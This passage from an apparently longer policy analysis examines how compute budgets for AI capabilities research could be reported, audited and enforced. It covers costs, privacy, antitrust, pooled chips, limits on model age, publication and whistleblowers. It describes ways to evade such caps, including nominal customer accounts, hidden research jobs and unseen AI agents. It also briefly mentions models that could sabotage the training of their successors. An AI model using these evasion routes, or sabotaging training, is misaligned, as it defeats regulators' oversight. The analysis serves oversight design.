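| Chips | Invoices and cluster schedules | A common unit for all chip types, and evidence that idle chips were idle |
| Customer requests | Account, model, time and tokens | Who commissioned the work in large accounts, and whether the exchange fed into training |
| Research jobs | Owner, chips and running time | The purpose of each job, and the agent that started it |
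| Purchased data | Contracts and payments | The compute that the supplier used |

Most of the additional reporting would cover the purpose of the work and the links between records. Developers have less commercial reason to keep this information, so they would have to build new systems to collect it.

### An official estimate of the burden

The closest official estimate comes from a US Commerce Department proposal in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify the department every quarter if they planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The department would then have sent questions about training, security and safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

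The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, and estimated that complying would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies split this equally, each would need about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter.

Larsen and Dean's report would come out every two weeks. At 83 hours each, 26 reports would take about 2,170 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. That estimate is probably too low, because a compute report has to account for every chip, while the Commerce questions mostly asked for descriptions. But even 20 times as much work would need only about 20 full-time people.

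The proposal apparently never became a rule. It depended on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists no final version. Omaar (2024) had objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could miss capable models and burden open-source projects.

The penalties would also have been weak. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) mentions a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. At $2 per chip-hour, $10,000 rents 5,000 H100s for one hour. The risk of prison might worry an executive more, but deterring a company from breaking a compute budget would take much larger fines.

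### Storage, auditors and proof

Storing customers' text would be cheap. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed test of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which implies that one H100 can process roughly 8,000 tokens a second with that model. At four bytes per token, 700,000 serving chips would process about 1.9 petabytes of text a day. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping the last 90 days would cost around $3.5 million a month, compared with about $1.5 billion a month to rent a million chips at $2 an hour. The text would probably take less space, since larger models run more slowly.

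Auditors would be affordable too. Fifty of them at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, while Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost 400 times that. Scher's precedent for stationing them permanently is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. It may be harder to find people who can recognise AI research and are willing to audit it instead of doing it.

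The amount of computing needed to check the log depends on how much the auditor trusts the developer's systems. The larger of the two customer entries in Larsen and Dean's sample log used 310 chip-hours. Rerunning 420 entries of that size would take about 130,000 chip-hours, or 0.04% of what a million chips provide in two weeks. An auditor who also wanted to check how long requests took would need more chip-hours.

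Rerunning a request requires access to the model, which the developer may not want to give. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and outside collaborators, instead produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave a particular answer. According to Help Net Security, producing the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference. Proving the same 420 entries would use 2.8% of the developer's compute, more than half of what a 5% cap allows for capabilities research. Proving every request would take about 50 million more chips. Cryptographic proof is currently practical only for small samples, and it does not show who sent the request or why.

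### What the records reveal

An auditor would read only a few hundred entries, a tiny fraction of the customer text a large developer processes. The main privacy risk is that the developer has to keep everyone's text so that the auditor can choose a sample later. Hackers could steal the stored text, and courts could demand it. The system could instead select requests at random as they arrive and keep only those, which would require much less storage, but the developer must not be able to predict or influence the selection.

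Using AI reviewers could reduce how much of a company's information people see. The AI Futures Project points out that a company can shut down an AI auditor and wipe its memory after an inspection. Scher describes a similar review of research code, in which the AI would tell inspectors only whether the code broke a rule. Someone would still have to check that the AI reviewed the right code and that the code could not manipulate it.

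Request metadata is less sensitive than the text of the requests, but it can still show which companies use a model, how much and when. The developer already holds this information for billing, so the added privacy loss comes from sharing it with an auditor.

Finer reporting could reveal a developer's work to competitors. A report every two weeks might show when a large training run began, and a job log would name the code and datasets it used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged a similar risk when the company published a measure of its progress in pre-training. He said the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", according to thezvi. OpenAI published them anyway because it considered shared safety measures more urgent.

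Fist and colleagues think such concerns are manageable. They argue that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical trends, so publishing them should not change who is ahead, though they make an exception for some recent breakthroughs. Their argument applies well to compute shares but less well to a full job log, which could reveal those breakthroughs.

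Much of this detail would not have to be public. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification by an auditor. The Commerce proposal would have kept companies' answers confidential under a law that bars publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. The protected system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would show even the auditor only the agreed report. But even a confidential log is a target for theft, because it brings together research details that a developer might otherwise keep in separate places.

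### Legal risk when rivals coordinate

US antitrust law makes some kinds of compute budget risky for the companies that agree to them. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal in themselves. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

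The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement between companies to slow AI development as a restriction of output. If the court decided this was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would probably not make it legal. A court might take a different view if the companies jointly invested in safety research and each set its own development schedule. Existing exemptions, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection.

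Developers could argue that a compute cap increases output, because it moves chips to customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, serving grows from 19% of compute to 51%. This argument might help under the rule of reason, but a court could still find that delaying better models would hurt customers more than the extra serving would help them.

The antitrust risk depends on who sets the cap. Competitors don't need to agree with each other if the law requires a cap or if one company decides to limit its own research. Holland & Knight adds that a developer can invite evaluators inside without coordinating with anyone. Amodei acknowledges that if several developers want to agree on a cap, they may need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions.

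Frequent public reports might also help rivals track each other's capacity and adjust their own plans. Confidential reports to a government would largely avoid this.

Rules that require companies to report on their suppliers could face a separate legal challenge. Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026) describes a state law that covers about 2,500 firms, including the big AI companies. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the duty to report greenhouse gases from a company's own operations and the power it uses, but ruled against reports due next year on emissions throughout companies' supply chains. California could still appeal. The ruling suggests that a developer's own chip-hours may be legally safer to demand than an estimate of its data suppliers' compute, though it does not settle what a compute law could require.

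### Separate chips for each use

A regulator could avoid tracking how chips move by forbidding most moves. Each chip would belong to either a serving pool or a research pool, and the developer would need approval to reassign it. The auditor could treat everything in the research pool as research and look for violations only in the serving pool.

The main cost is idle capacity. If DeepSeek had kept a separate pool of chips for serving customers, the 18% of chip-hours that research could use at night would have stood idle. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, these 9,840 chip-hours would have cost about $19,700 a day and raised the cost of serving customers by 23%.

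For a developer with 700,000 serving chips, the same pattern would leave an average of 129,000 idle, at a cost of about $2.3 billion a year. Separation may cause a smaller loss than that. Even without separation, a 5% cap would let a developer with a million chips use only 50,000 of the idle chips for capabilities research, saving it at most $0.9 billion a year on a separate research cluster. Safety research could use the rest if the budget allowed it. Even with separation, the developer could fill quiet hours with discounted batch work for customers.

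Idle chips also complicate a serving floor. If the floor counted only chips in use, those in the pool of 700,000 would average 57% of the developer's compute, below the 70% floor. The developer would need about 858,000 chips in the pool to reach the floor, leaving 142,000 for everything else instead of 300,000. A rule that required separate pools should therefore count idle serving chips toward the floor, as long as they really are idle.

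Separating the serving chips from the research chips would prevent companies from running research on serving chips at night, lending servers to training, and running bursts that use more chips than the research pool contains. An auditor could partly verify the separation by inspecting the network, since customer serving doesn't need fast connections to the research cluster. Controls on the serving chips, one of the mechanisms in Scher's catalogue, could also limit them to approved models, which would keep rollouts for unreleased models out of the serving pool.

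Even if serving and research use separate pools of chips, an internal agent could use a released model through a nominal customer account, because that model normally runs in the serving pool. The developer could also train on customer traffic or buy data from a firm that generated it with the developer's model. Research on other companies' chips would fall outside both pools. Separating the pools can replace much of the job log, but the auditor would still need to examine accounts, data purchases and suppliers.

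### Simpler limits on research

A regulator could instead accept a rough audit and set a stricter cap to compensate, such as 14% when it wants to keep research below 20%. It could do this before better measurements are available, then raise the cap toward 20% as audits improve.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that advances AI. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. The simplest definition, counting everything an AI company does, would end disputes about labels but would also remove the incentive to move compute to safety research or customers.

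The main weakness of a safety margin is that it penalizes honest developers. With a limit of 14%, a developer that reports accurately loses 30% of the research compute the regulator meant to allow, while one that fully exploits the error loses nothing. The stricter limit also makes cheating more attractive. If each doubling of research compute is worth the same, as in the earlier illustration, an extra chip-hour of research is worth 43% more under a 14% limit than under a 20% limit.

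With a 100% serving floor, the auditor would not need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because any research job would be a violation. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require such a pause on research with almost no further preparation, which could be decisive in an emergency. But the auditor would still have to tell genuine customers from nominal ones, and hiding research in customer work would become more valuable because no research would be legal. The floor would also stop safety work that needs chips, including new tests of models already on sale.

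Another option is to limit which models may do research. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor would check whether recent models were doing AI research and wouldn't have to measure research's share of compute. The public would often get a model before the developer could use it for research, and models would take longer to become capable of sabotaging the training of their successors. The rule would also slow progress most when models were improving fastest. Fist and colleagues report that AI's capabilities in software development double every seven months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model would be about 40% as capable as the newest one by the same measure.

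The main weakness of an age limit is that the auditor still has to recognise AI research, including research done through customer accounts or with a competitor's newer model. As with a waiting period for new models, the auditor doesn't have to measure exact shares of compute but still needs a complete inventory of chips. An age limit also lets the developer use as much compute as it likes for research with older models.

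### Publication and whistleblowers

Publishing research results reduces the benefit of using the safety share to improve capabilities, since competitors can use the results too. Auditors would mainly have to check that the developer had published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if the developer spent it all on capabilities. The share would rise toward 25% if the arrangement worked. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold particular results or code.

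The main weakness of publication is that it can spread dangerous advances, including to countries outside the agreement. Strict rules could also make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best code out of any experiment it had to publish. The AI Futures Project is more cautious about publishing all AI research under domestic rules than under an international agreement. Publication also cannot reveal an experiment the developer never declared, so the auditor would still need a record of what the chips did.

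Whistleblowers can reveal things that wouldn't appear in a log, such as an instruction to route research through a friendly contractor. If harsh penalties and legal protection made them reliable enough, as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, a regulator would need much less customer and research data than a detailed log contains.

Scher cites as a financial model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects. It has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Even if every award were at the 30% maximum, that would mean at least $6.7 billion in sanctions, which suggests that informants can expose a lot of misconduct when fines are large. At the same percentages, an informant would receive only $1,000 to $3,000 of the $10,000 fine in the Commerce proposal.

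Informants also need a safe way to report. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked the Commerce Department for a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. Scher suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly confirm that no forbidden research is taking place. A manager would then have to deceive or recruit more people to hide a diversion.

The main weakness of relying on whistleblowers is that somebody has to know about the diversion and be willing to report it. Employees with valuable shares in the company may stay silent, and staff may not realise that a project breaches the budget. Automation could make this worse, because a small group could direct thousands of AI agents without telling the colleagues who would once have done the work. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a large conspiracy than a few people with access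 to many chips.

### What freed chips can earn

Chips that can switch between research and customer service make diversion possible, but they also make a slowdown cheaper. If research chips could not serve customers, a cap would leave many of them idle. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers' share of compute rises by 32 percentage points, or 320,000 chips for a developer with a million. At $2 per chip-hour, those chips would cost about $5.6 billion a year.

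If those chips earned $1.60 an hour, the rental price estimated earlier, they would bring in about $4.5 billion, or 80% of their cost. Current prices may be higher. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the price of renting H100s on a one-year contract has risen 60% in the past year, according to the Hindustan Times. Customers would also get faster answers and looser usage limits.

This revenue is a strong reason to prefer detailed reporting to fixed pools or idle chips. The storage and auditors in the examples above would together cost less than $70 million a year. Even if the real cost were ten times higher, it would be far below the value of 320,000 working chips. A developer with fixed pools could still move research chips to customer service when the cap began, but it could not adjust quickly as demand changed.

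The earnings would probably fall if every developer moved chips to customers at once. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute available to customers grows about 2.7 times, and prices might have to drop a lot before customers used it all. Today's shortage suggests that some demand for the extra compute already exists, though it is hard to know how much.

Revenue from freed chips can also weaken the slowdown over time, because developers can spend it on more chips. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If its fleet grew at the same rate, after one year a 20% cap would allow as much research as 80% of today's fleet. That is more than the 66% in Larsen and Dean's example without a cap. A regulator could prevent this by setting the cap in chip-hours or lowering the percentage as fleets grew, and developers could still earn money from the additional chips.
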